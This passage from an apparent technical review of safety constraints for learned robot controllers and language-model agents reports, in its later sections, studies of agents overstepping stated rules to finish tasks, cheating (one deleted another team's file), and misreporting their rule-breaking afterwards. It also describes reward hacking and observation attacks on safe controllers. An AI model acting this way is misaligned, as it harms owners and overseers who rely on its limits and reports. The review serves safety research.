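The guarantee also applies to each point on the path separately. Suppose the network proposes a path straight through the centre of the 1 m obstacle, and ASAP corrects it in one step. Points in the first half of the obstacle move back to the near edge, and points in the second half move on to the far edge. All the points now satisfy the constraint, but the path jumps 2 m through the obstacle. With several steps, the network can rearrange the points between corrections. On the stacking task, ASAP with four steps scored 1.75, compared with 1.15 when the program corrected only the final path, although scores varied by about 0.8 between runs. A tester should therefore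 measure the largest gap between neighbouring points and check the lines between them for collisions.

Another approach is to account for how the robot moves while generating its path. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) refines the path at every denoising step with model predictive control. This uses a model of the robot's motion, so it should rule out jumps the robot can't make. The researchers report better safety and task success than earlier methods for a Franka arm in four simulated settings, three of them with moving obstacles. They also tested the method on a real arm.

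## Testing on unfamiliar states and altered observations

The layouts above expose traps, but they mostly use the same kinds of obstacles and sensor readings as in training. A learned region can also fail because its input has changed. The robot arm's barrier failed when obstacles varied at random, and a region learned from one vehicle can be wrong for another. A repulsive field is less affected by this kind of change because it computes its push from the obstacle's current position.

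### When the obstacle moves

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduced a simple test called the lava world. An agent on a grid has to reach a goal without stepping into a lake of lava. It trains on a single layout and is then tested on layouts where the safe bridge across the lake is one cell higher or lower.

Agents trained for a million steps with each of two standard reinforcement learning algorithms had average scores of −72.5 and −78.5 on the shifted layout. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. The agents received the entire grid as input, including the lava's new position. But the lava had never moved in training, so a policy that memorised the route scored as well there as one that responded to the lava.

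Leike and colleagues suggested two ways for an agent to pass the test. It can sense the lava while moving, or it can choose a route that stays as far as possible from the lava it saw in training, which leaves room for the lava to shift slightly. They ruled out training on many different bridges, because the shifted bridge would then be familiar.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the test with four language models. Each model received a text drawing of the grid and a list of moves, but no description of the goal or the dangers. Average scores ranged from −55 to −7, and the best possible score is about 40. In one failed run, GPT-5-mini's reasoning wrongly placed it level with the safe gap, so it moved up into a lava tile. Like the taxi model that confused intersections, it failed because it tracked its position incorrectly. These models are now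 well behind the best ones, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Smaller models that Çağatan and Zhao trained on the task did well.

Cinun and Hu (2026) ran a more realistic test in *SAFTER*. They trained navigation policies for a simulated robot dog on five maps of round obstacles, then tested them on three unfamiliar maps. The small shift added obstacles and swapped the start and goal areas. The medium shift narrowed the passages between rows of obstacles. The large shift changed the obstacles' sizes, added a square one and narrowed the gaps further. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal, including runs with a real robot in two indoor layouts.

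| Method | Training maps | Small shift | Medium shift | Large shift | Real layout 1 | Real layout 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no filter | – | 34 | 21 | 17 | 10 | 0 |
| SEA-Nav | 91 | 94 | 51 | 0 | 57 | 13 |
| CBF-RL | 85 | 61 | 46 | 31 | 63 | 0 |
| Barrier filter on current distance | 90 | 69 | 48 | 34 | 57 | 17 |
| SAFTER | 99.7 | 99 | 89 | 61 | 73 | 77 |

Results on the training maps did not reliably predict the other results. SEA-Nav did better than CBF-RL, another earlier method for training safe navigation, on the training maps and the small shift, but it failed in every run on the large shift. The policy with no filter had also reached 90% success during training.

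SAFTER's filter determines whether the robot could still brake to a standstill after the proposed action by predicting the braking path and checking 120 laser readings at 20 moments along it. The laser gives the obstacles' current positions, so the filter can't be relying on a memorised map. Even so, the robot fell or hit something in 39% of the runs on the large shift. The filter's proof covers a simplified robot that follows speed commands continuously, whereas the tested robot walked on four legs and received a new command ten times a second. That difference may account for some of the failures.

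Cinun and Hu then kept the same filter and changed only the policy's training, so that updates no longer accounted for how the filter would alter proposed actions. Success on the large shift fell from 61% to 6%. If the filter's guarantee had held on the robot, it would have protected both policies from collisions, however badly they were trained. In practice, this filter depends heavily on a planner trained to account for its corrections.

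The same problem occurs outside robotics. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to manage simulated diabetes patients. Policies that met their safety constraints in training often violated them on new patients. Adding a filter that predicted each action's effect increased the time patients' blood sugar stayed in the target range, with gains of 13–14% for the strongest policies.

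### When a world model predicts an impossible escape

A filter built on a world model evaluates an action by its predicted consequences. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) simulated a car that had to avoid a round region and a rectangular one. The training data did not show what happens when the car enters the rectangle. When the world model predicted a drive into it, the predicted car jumped straight out to a safe position. Researchers call such a plausible but wrong prediction a hallucination. The safety filter's value is the lowest safety margin along the predicted path, so if the model replaces the dangerous part of the path with safe positions, the value stays positive and the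 filter allows the action.

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors were concentrated in situations with little training data. The model tends to reconstruct an unfamiliar scene as the nearest familiar one. For an unseen maze, it can put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze. A planner using that reconstruction would detour around nonexistent walls and drive into real ones. On ten unfamiliar tasks, the model's predictions were much worse than repeating the last video frame.

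Seo and colleagues' remedy is to treat unreliable predictions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state, each as a probability distribution, and measure how much the networks disagree:

u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

H measures how spread out a distribution is. If every network predicts the same wide spread, the outcome is noisy but the networks agree, and u is zero. If each predicts a narrow spread in a different place, u is large, which suggests that they have seen too little data. The safety margin ℓ then becomes:

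min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)}

Here ε is the uncertainty threshold and κ is a positive scaling constant. With κ = 1 and ε = 0.5, a predicted state with a margin of +1 but an uncertainty of 0.8 gets a new margin of −0.3, which counts as a failure. The filter computes its backward reachable tube from these new margins, so it also keeps the robot out of states from which it could no longer avoid unfamiliar territory.

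They set ε by measuring u on recordings held out of training and choosing a value that most of those recordings rarely exceed. This limits how often the filter treats familiar situations as unfamiliar, but not how often it treats dangerous situations as familiar, because nobody has examples of the unknown dangers to calibrate on.

The filter's ability to detect unsafe states depends heavily on the exact threshold. In one test, the car trained on 1,000 safe drives that never entered the forbidden area. With the calibrated threshold, the filter correctly labelled 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, it correctly labelled only 43% of the unsafe states.

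They also tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each filter ran in 1,000 trials.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| World model, no uncertainty threshold | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Threshold on disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
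| Threshold that also counts ordinary noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The threshold on disagreement cut failures by a third and slightly increased successes. But the filter overrode the planner about five times as often, more trials ran out of time, and one trial in five still failed. Counting ordinary noise as uncertainty prevented a few more failures but left more than a quarter of the trials unfinished.

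### When the networks agree and are wrong

Disagreement among the networks reveals only the errors they don't share. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks had all learned the normal speed, so they made similar wrong predictions in the zone, and the uncertainty score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed.

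Their own filter uses the error it can observe. After each step, it compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one inferred from the new camera image. Recent errors determine a radius q, and the filter then takes the worst value within that distance of the next prediction ẑ:

V_cautious = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

When the predictions have been accurate, q is small and the filter behaves almost normally. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, so q grew and the filter steered away in time.

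Cao and Bansal also compared the filters on a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they delayed the camera images or changed the model's time step, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures but often stalled. The filter based on observed error completed more tasks and failed less often than the two other filters tested. They also replayed recorded failures with delayed images on a real arm carrying a tomato in a dustpan. There, the filter based on observed error prevented twice as many spills as the best competing filter.

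This method becomes more cautious only after it detects a wrong prediction, so it can't prevent a crash caused by the first error. Cao and Bansal say it offers no formal safety guarantee. A braking formula has a similar weakness on an icy road if nobody updates its friction value.

### When the internal code leaves out the obstacle

A filter on a latent state receives only the code z and the proposed action u, so if two situations have the same code, the filter must give the same answer for the same action. When that action is safe in one situation and dangerous in the other, the answer is wrong for one of them. More caution about predictions, a larger classifier or more labels can't fix this, because the code has lost the information needed to tell the two situations apart.

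Mootz and colleagues measured how much over-caution this causes in the maze with the randomly placed block. Because two recorded situations almost never have exactly the same code, the researchers grouped similar codes and actions into cells. They defined the overlap as the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one dangerous action. To refuse every dangerous action, a filter that gives one answer per cell must also refuse all the safe actions in these cells. If 40 out of 100 safe actions are in such cells, the filter must refuse at least those 40.

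Trained filters can distinguish actions within a cell, so the overlap describes the code rather than a filter's exact performance. Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of dangerous actions so that the comparison would be fair. The three designs differ in where safety labels enter training.

| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted |
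|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on the finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% |
| The training of the world model itself | 94–96% | 32% | 12% |
| A separate encoder beside the world model | 44–46% | 16% | 3% |

With the first two codes, nearly every safe action shared a cell with a dangerous one. The separate encoder roughly halved both this overlap and the share of safe actions refused, which fits its filter's much higher goal rate in the earlier comparison. Smaller cells reduced the overlap for all three designs, but the separate encoder still had by far the least.

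The block was visible in the images that all three encoders received. But a world model trains its encoder mainly to predict the next code, and a code can be easy to predict while omitting an obstacle. Moving the block changed the ordinary world model's code by about 1/80,000 of the usual distance between scenes. Its filter made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs that differed only in the block's position, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. Adding safety labels to the world model's training changed little.

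All three filters accepted about 2% of dangerous actions overall, but the one on the ordinary world model accepted 15% of the actions that the block made dangerous. The maze's walls never move, so a filter can learn to avoid them from the ball's position alone. A tester who looked only at the overall rate would miss the filter's weakness with the block. Two of the three designs had only one training run, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other robots.

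### When something alters the observation

Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that policies which normally met their safety limits could violate them when someone slightly changed their observations, sometimes with no loss of reward. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker can cause such violations without access to the controller's network. The attacker needs recordings of safe behaviour on the same task and a matching environment to practise in.

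Fan and colleagues tested simulated cars and drones that had to stay within a boundary or below a speed limit. An attacker could change every number in the observation by up to a fixed amount. The units differ between tasks, so the sizes of the changes aren't directly comparable. The table gives the average violation cost per episode at the largest change reported for each task. Each unsafe step adds at most 1 to the cost, and episodes last up to 300 steps, or 1,001 in the road simulator.

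| Task | Largest change to each number | Normal cost | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, stay within a boundary | 0.20 | 1.1 | 125 |
| Car, corridor and speed limit | 0.20 | 0.1 | 257 |
| Drone, stay within a boundary | 0.05 | 0.2 | 55 |
| Drone, corridor and speed limit | 0.20 | 0.0 | 256 |
| Road simulator, speed limit | 0.007 | 0.01 | 12 |

Violations often could not be detected from reward alone. In the road simulator, reward fell only from 257 to 247 at the largest change. For the drone in the corridor, reward rose from 829 to 964 as the changes got larger, while the violation cost rose from 9 to 256.

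Some policies were fragile even without an attacker. Random changes of up to 0.10 to the observations raised the drone's cost in the corridor from 0 to 129. Ordinary sensor noise of that size could therefore be dangerous for such a controller.

Fan and colleagues also ran a small wheeled robot around an indoor track. They changed the compressed camera code and speed readings that reached its controller, but not the real scene. With these changes, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without interference and in all five with random changes of the same size, so a test with random noise would not have revealed this weakness.

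Defensive training on altered observations protected the simulated car well against random noise, but under attack it lowered the car's cost only from 97 to about 65–72. The same kind of training raised the cost for the drone in the corridor from 66 to between 108 and 259.

A better defence penalised the policy during training if a small change in the observation would change its action a lot. The best version reduced the car's cost from 97 to 0.8 and the drone's from 66 to 0, but normal performance worsened, with the drone's reward falling from 1,137 to 553. Driving more slowly also helped. Cars trained with another method earned 7–15% less reward but had no violations when observations changed by up to 0.10. At 0.20, their cost was 29–68, compared with 257 for the faster car.

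A repulsive field also reacts to false readings. With the gain and radius of influence both set to 1, an obstacle 0.5 m away produces a push of 4. If the sensor reports 0.6 m instead, the push falls to about 1.9. An engineer can calculate this effect from the formula and add clearance for the largest expected error, whereas finding the most harmful small change to a trained network's input usually requires a search.

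### Why a planner can find errors without an attacker

A planner's search for reward can find mistakes in a learned boundary that random testing misses. Suppose one candidate plan in a thousand crosses the forbidden region but is wrongly predicted to be safe, and these plans are shortcuts with unusually high reward. A tester who checks 100 random plans has about a 10% chance of finding one. A planner that scores 9,000 plans, as the search studied by Tian and colleagues does in 30 rounds, has a better than 99.9% chance if the draws are independent. If it finds one, it chooses that plan because it has the best score.

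In the maze study, Mootz and colleagues calibrated the threshold on random actions, so the 2% limit applies to dangerous actions drawn in the same way. It may not hold for a planner's actions, which aren't chosen at random. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the limit to planned actions for future work.

There is little direct evidence of a planner exploiting a learned cost in pursuit of reward. The closest example here comes from Seo and colleagues and involves the safety policy that takes over in an emergency. This policy chooses the action with the highest predicted safety. Suppose braking leaves a true margin of 0.2, which the model predicts correctly, while an unfamiliar swerve leaves a true margin of −0.5 but a predicted margin of +0.9. The policy will swerve because that action has the higher predicted margin. In the block-pulling task, the filter without an uncertainty threshold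 made this kind of mistake, proposing unfamiliar actions whose safety it had overestimated.

Leike and colleagues warned that an agent can exploit slight errors in a learned reward where people have given too little feedback. The same can happen with a fixed reward. In another of their grid worlds, an agent must cross an island without entering the water. Çağatan and Zhao found that small language models trained on this task often walked into the water. The models misidentified water as the goal, and training reinforced the mistake because drowning early lost fewer points than wandering for a long time. The fault lay in the fixed scoring rule, so the case only illustrates how optimisation can reward entering a forbidden region.

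Penalising uncertainty stops a planner from exploiting some of these errors, but not those where all the networks agree on a wrong prediction, as in the slippery zone. Another remedy is to search for the errors and collect data where they occur. Hansen and Wang had a planner look for actions on which the world model was likely to hallucinate, carry them out and record what happened. With 50 recordings for each of ten unfamiliar tasks, the planner's average score rose from 0.28 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.36 achieved with recordings from expert policies.

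Searching for errors in a learned forbidden region means sending the robot toward the states where its model is least reliable, which is much safer in a simulator than on a real machine. Retraining changes the learned cost, so the same planner may run into different errors afterward. Testers therefore have to repeat the search after each round of training.

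## Prohibitions given to language models in words

A robot can also receive its forbidden region as a sentence. Many recent robots use a language model, a network trained mainly on text, to turn a request into a list of steps, which simpler controllers carry out. The owner can tell such a robot "do not enter the kitchen" without supplying coordinates, labels or a penalty. This is far more convenient than training a boundary, but the sentence doesn't specify which positions are forbidden, and nothing forces the model's next step to comply with it.

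Suppose the owner asks the robot to collect the cups from every room and take them to the utility room, and to keep out of the kitchen because the floor is wet. The shortest route runs through the kitchen. The robot could end up on the wet floor for three different reasons:

- **It connects the words to the wrong places.** The kitchen opens onto the dining room, and the robot treats the tiles beyond the counter as part of the dining room.
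- **It loses the rule.** After an hour, the software shortens the record of the conversation to save space. The summary lists the remaining cups but leaves out the kitchen.
- **It puts the task first.** The other door to the utility room is locked. The model's own notes say that the kitchen is off limits, but it goes through anyway because the cups have to get there.

The robot can take the same path in each case, so the path alone may not reveal the cause. A tester can ask the model to mark the kitchen on a floor plan, which can show whether it has linked the word to the wrong place. The tester can also check whether the rule was still in the text the model received just before the bad step. If the marked plan and the text were both right, the model probably put the goal ahead of the rule.

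### Connecting the words to places

Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Do That!*, tested a similar kitchen rule in a simulated house. They first gave two language models a labelled picture of the house from above and asked each for a route. They then tried a system called STPR, in which a language model writes a short program that checks whether any given point in the house is forbidden. The system scatters 1,000 points through the forbidden region and treats them as obstacles, and a conventional path planner finds the route. The table shows the share of ten runs that gave a correct answer.

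| Prohibition | GPT-4o alone | o3-mini-high alone | STPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a security camera's view | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Avoid a hidden hole | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep out of the kitchen if an animal is there | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Keep a safe distance from the fireplace | 0% | 10% | 100% |

In the camera and kitchen scenarios, no permitted route existed, so the correct answer was to report this. GPT-4o always drew a route anyway, through the forbidden area, through solid objects, or both. In STPR, the program for the kitchen rule blocked the doorway, and the path planner then determined that no route existed in its grid.

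Both models are now old, and ten runs is a small sample, but the gap is too large to be chance. However, STPR depends on the quality of the program, and the smallest model tested never wrote a working one. Sparse points can also leave holes in the boundary. With 100 points instead of 1,000, the camera and fireplace scenarios produced invalid paths. The researchers supplied the positions of objects as text, so the experiment doesn't show whether a robot could recognise the kitchen through its own camera.

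A robot that avoids every object might also seem to understand a prohibition. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) checks for this by placing two objects in a scene and naming only one in the constraint. A controller then drives the robot arm toward each object in turn. A filter that connects the words to the right object blocks contact with that object and allows contact with the other.

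A model may identify an object correctly but not move accordingly. In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, Bae, Han and colleagues (2026) built 625 kitchen scenarios in which a robot passes an obstacle on its way to a goal. They kept the room and route the same and changed only the obstacle, which was living (a baby), fragile (a vase) or robust (a trash bin). A careful robot would give the baby the most room and pass it most slowly. The models could tell which obstacles needed more care, but none of the robot policies consistently moved that way, even with an explicit safety prompt. Models that write a navigation program did better when they chose the clearance and speed in a separate step before writing the program, instead of doing both at once. The study covered only fairly small open models, so larger ones may do better.

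### Hazards that nobody names

Owners can't list every danger, so a household planner must also work out some prohibitions itself. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on this in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. It can achieve the goal by leaving the knife on the table or putting it in a drawer. The model is told that a child is near but is given no rule about knives. A program then checks whether the plan works and whether any step triggers a danger.

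Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best planner, failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of 1,044 difficult tasks, but just over 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest, but nearly one in five of its working plans triggered a danger. Among 18 open models, the share of working plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose steeply with model size. The share of plans that avoided danger, whether or not they worked, stayed between 38% and 57%. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked. Zhang and colleagues ran the proprietary models in November 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about today's best models.

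Stating the rule seems to help a great deal. In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks with an explicit constraint, such as opening the refrigerator before picking up the salmon. In 200 tests, one plan from GPT-5.6 Sol broke the safety rule, and none from Claude Sonnet 5 did. But the checker examined the safety rule only in plans without a step that was impossible when the robot reached it, and 73% of GPT-5.6 Sol's plans and 55.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's contained such a step. It checked the rule in 54 plans from GPT-5.6 Sol and 69 from Claude Sonnet 5. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which probably made their planning worse.

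*SLoSa* also shows what kind of training teaches a small model to follow a stated rule. A model trained on plans without constraints broke the rule in 80% of its plans that reached the goal. The rate was 0.8% when the rule made the obvious plan unacceptable in every training task, and 5.4% when half the rules made no difference to the right plan.

### Keeping the rule in view

A language model works from the text it is given, which grows throughout a long task. When the text gets too long, the software usually replaces the older part with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how this affects rules. Seven models worked as office assistants under a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later received a request that would break the rule.

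No model broke the rule while it was in context. After one round of summarising, models broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule. Among 81 summaries examined more closely, the 18 that kept the rule led to no violations, while 40% of the 63 that dropped it led to violations. Violations returned to zero when the software put the original rule back after every summary.

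House rules are especially likely to be broken after summarising. Summarising raised violations of arbitrary company policies by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing someone's social security number, by only 6. A model may refuse to reveal the number without a reminder, but it has no general reason to stay out of a particular family's kitchen unless told to.

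A model can also stop obeying a rule that is still in its context. In Gamage's *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), models investigated a computer fault under a list of required and prohibited behaviours. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at the fifth turn of the conversation and 33% at the sixteenth, but it included a required incident number every time. A robot that still announces each step as instructed could therefore have stopped obeying the kitchen rule, and a supervisor who checks only the announcements would miss it. However, Gemma 4 31B was almost unaffected, and nobody has shown that models stop obeying bans on dangerous actions as quickly as these formatting rules.

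### Putting the rule before the task

A test of priority needs a task that the model can't finish without breaking the rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 office scenarios of this kind. In one, a payment needs two signatures and one is missing. The right response is to do the permitted part, stop and report. Twelve open models attempted each task with the rule either in the user's instruction or in a company document. In some runs, the software also added an instruction not to leave the task incomplete and sent up to six automatic reminders to finish. The table gives the average share of runs with a violation.

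| Where the rule appeared | No added push to finish | Push to finish |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Company document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Very few of these violations happened because the model missed or forgot the rule. When the rule was in a document and the software pushed the model to finish, 98.3% of violations came after the rule had appeared on the model's screen. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the model had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. It usually gave the user's goal as its reason for overriding the rule. The share of these runs with violations ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

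The difference between the two rows matters for a household robot, because it may be less likely to obey a note on the kitchen door than the owner's spoken request. One likely reason is that developers train models to rank a user's instructions above text the models find while working. This protects against malicious text, but it also makes models less likely to follow legitimate rules they find in writing.

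*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study by the same group, examined supervision. Three open models under pressure to finish broke the rule in 68.8% of runs when left alone, 65.3% when a simulated user kept expressing trust, and 41.7% when the user asked the model to justify each completed step. Asking models to keep written notes on the basis for each decision also reduced violations on average, but gpt-oss-20b kept the notes in all 48 runs and still broke the rule in 54.2% of them, the same rate as without them.

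### What a separate checker can catch

STPR stores the forbidden region outside the conversation, and its path planner can't plan a path through the region to reach the goal. The robot therefore can't reach the wet floor by losing the rule or putting the task first. It could still get there if the program marks the wrong part of the house as the kitchen. *SafeInferCom* (2026) acknowledges that its formal checker for robot plans doesn't cover mistakes in translating the task, missing facts in the symbolic model, or failures of perception and movement.

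A checker can reject a bad plan more easily than it can get the model to produce a good one. Xu and colleagues returned the checker's objections to small trained planners for up to three rounds, which raised success from 62% to 68% for one version and from 74% to 77.5% for a better-trained one. In a test with a real arm stacking blocks, the checker accepted 19 of the better-trained planner's 30 plans, and the arm completed 14. The other five failed because the arm placed blocks imprecisely or couldn't reach high enough. The system in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) stops after three rejected plans and asks a person for help.

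### Stating a rule and obeying it

Software agents also break rules to finish ordinary work. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

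The tracker is good evidence that agents differ widely in how they treat limits on a task, but its percentages don't measure how often agents enter forbidden states, because cheating is related to that but not the same. An agent that tampers with its own score has cheated even if nobody listed a forbidden state, while a robot that misreads its map and drives into a forbidden kitchen has entered one without cheating.

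A model's statements about a prohibition are weak evidence that it will obey. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models cybersecurity tests with explicit rules, and all five broke the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking a model afterwards isn't a reliable check either. When AISI questioned the models about their rule-breaking, they said it was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

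A model that states a rule correctly has some representation of it, and Chen's results show that this representation can affect the model's behavior. One model broke a rule in 60% of runs when given a summary that omitted it, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. But Lee and colleagues' models often broke rules they had just written down when the task required breaking them. In those cases the rule worked like a soft penalty, although whoever wrote it meant it as a hard constraint. A fair test of the household robot would therefore be to lock the other door to the utility room, tell the robot to finish the job, and see whether it stops outside the kitchen and reports that it can't.

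## Proving the boundary and bounding the failure rate

The locked-door test shows what one robot does in one situation, but a safety constraint must also hold in situations nobody has tried. For small enough networks, engineers can prove that a learned boundary is valid everywhere in a given region. For larger ones, they can use test runs without failures to put an upper limit on how often the system fails.

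### What has to be proved

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, set out two conditions for a neural barrier B:

1. B is negative at every forbidden state.
2. At every state where B is zero or more, some permitted action satisfies dB/dt ≥ −αB.

A boundary can be more cautious than necessary and still fail the second condition. The car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 2.5 m to stop from 5 m/s and 10 m from 10 m/s. Suppose a network has learned these distances, and zero at rest, but joins them with straight lines, so it overstates the stopping distance at speeds in between. At 4 m/s it requires 2 m, although the car needs only 1.6 m. A car 2 m from the wall at that speed is on the learned boundary. Under full braking, it slows to 2 m/s with 0.8 m left, where the network requires 1 m, so B has fallen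 to −0.2. The car stops short of the wall, but no action could have kept it inside the learned safe set, so a filter using this barrier would reach a state where no action meets its condition.

Ordinary training checks both conditions only at sampled states, so a loss of zero doesn't prove that they hold everywhere. Suppose the samples in a closed aisle are 10 cm apart and B is −1 at each of them. If B can change by 50 per metre, it can rise to +1.5 halfway between two samples and return to −1 at the next. Bhave and Khound (2026) note in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* that penalising violations at samples does not by itself produce a valid barrier.

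A limit on steepness closes the gap. If B can change by at most 10 per metre, it can't rise above −0.5 anywhere in that aisle. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, work out how dense the samples must be for the second condition, in a system that moves in steps. Suppose that at every sample, the next value of B exceeds (1 − α) times the current value by at least a spare margin δ. Then no step from the safe set leaves it, provided that every state in the set lies within a distance ε of a sample, where:

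ε ≤ (δ + (1 − α)b) / (L_B L_f)

L_B is the steepest slope of B, and L_f is the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. The number b is the lowest value of B in the part of the set being tested. With δ = 0.1, α = 0.2, L_B = 1 and L_f = 2, every state next to the boundary, where b = 0, must have a sample within 0.05. Where B is at least 1, a sample within 0.45 is enough.

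The number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) tested an earlier method, which relies on steepness limits, on a model of interacting species. The method used a million samples for two species and 64 million for three, and the three-species run had not converged after 12 hours.

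### Bounding a network over a whole box

Linear bound propagation analyzes a box of inputs, defined by a range for each input, instead of individual samples. It computes two linear functions that the network's output must lie between everywhere in the box.

A network with two ReLU neurons is enough to show the steps. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose x is a robot's distance in metres from the end of a corridor whose last 2 m are closed, and the network computes this barrier:

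B = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 1.6, where a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(x − 1)

B is positive beyond 2.2 m. The first condition requires it to be negative for every x from 0 to 2.

1. **Bound each neuron.** The first neuron's input runs from 0 to 2, so a₁ = x throughout the box. The second neuron's input runs from −1 to 1, so the neuron is on in only part of the box. Its output is never below 0 and never above the straight line joining its values at the two ends, which is x/2.
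2. **Combine the bounds.** B is largest when a₂ is smallest, so B ≤ x − 1.6. It is smallest when a₂ is largest, so B ≥ 0.75x − 1.6. Across the box, B therefore lies between −1.6 and 0.4.
3. **Check the sign.** The upper bound is positive and the lower bound is negative, so the answer is unclear.
4. **Split the box.** From 0 to 1 m, the second neuron is off, and B = x − 1.6, which is at most −0.6. From 1 to 2 m, it is on, and B = 0.5x − 1.1, which is at most −0.1. B is negative in both halves, which proves the first condition.

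A better choice of line can make the split unnecessary. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that can use any line s(x − 1) with slope s between 0 and 1 as the lower bound for the second neuron. With s = 1, the first pass already gives B ≤ 0.5x − 1.1.

The second condition also requires bounds on the slope of B, which in the unsplit box lies between 0.5 and 1. Vertovec and colleagues bound the robot's dynamics with a straight line plus an error term, then bound the product of slope and velocity. In the systems they consider, the rate of change of B is linear in the action, so the best action is always at an extreme of the permitted range, such as full braking, and the program only has to check those extremes. In the corridor, a robot that can drive at 1 m/s in either direction raises B by at least 0.5 per second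 when it drives away from the closed part, so it can meet the condition wherever B is zero or more, and the barrier is valid.

### How large a barrier anyone can prove

Earlier verification methods often gave the exact formulas to a general-purpose solver, which searched for a state that violates them. Vertovec and colleagues' method divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and splits any region where the check is inconclusive along its longest edge. They compared it with dReal, a general-purpose solver, on identically trained networks. Their six test systems have two to four state variables and include a cart balancing a pole and a drone avoiding a round obstacle.

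| Neurons in each hidden layer | Bound propagation | Regions examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | No result |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | No result |

The method proved all six barriers on a desktop computer with an old graphics card, and it was more than 300 times faster than dReal in the cases where dReal finished. Most of the splitting happened where B or the margin in the second condition was close to zero. The method can also find a state that disproves a barrier, and engineers can add that state to the training data.

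These networks are still small, and size isn't the only difficulty. In the last row, a network with two layers of 64 neurons took seconds on some systems and 36 minutes on another. By comparison, the robot arm barrier of Ravula and Ramesh had seven to eleven inputs, and its safety also depended on a decoder network.

Proving a planner safe is harder than proving a barrier valid. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of automated drug delivery, points out that tools that check a network in isolation can't prove that the whole system stays safe over time. The planner's output changes the state, which becomes its next input, so looseness in the bounds can build up. If each step makes the computed range of possible positions 10% too wide, after 50 steps the range is about 117 times as wide as it should be. A barrier avoids this build-up because its proof covers only one step at a time.

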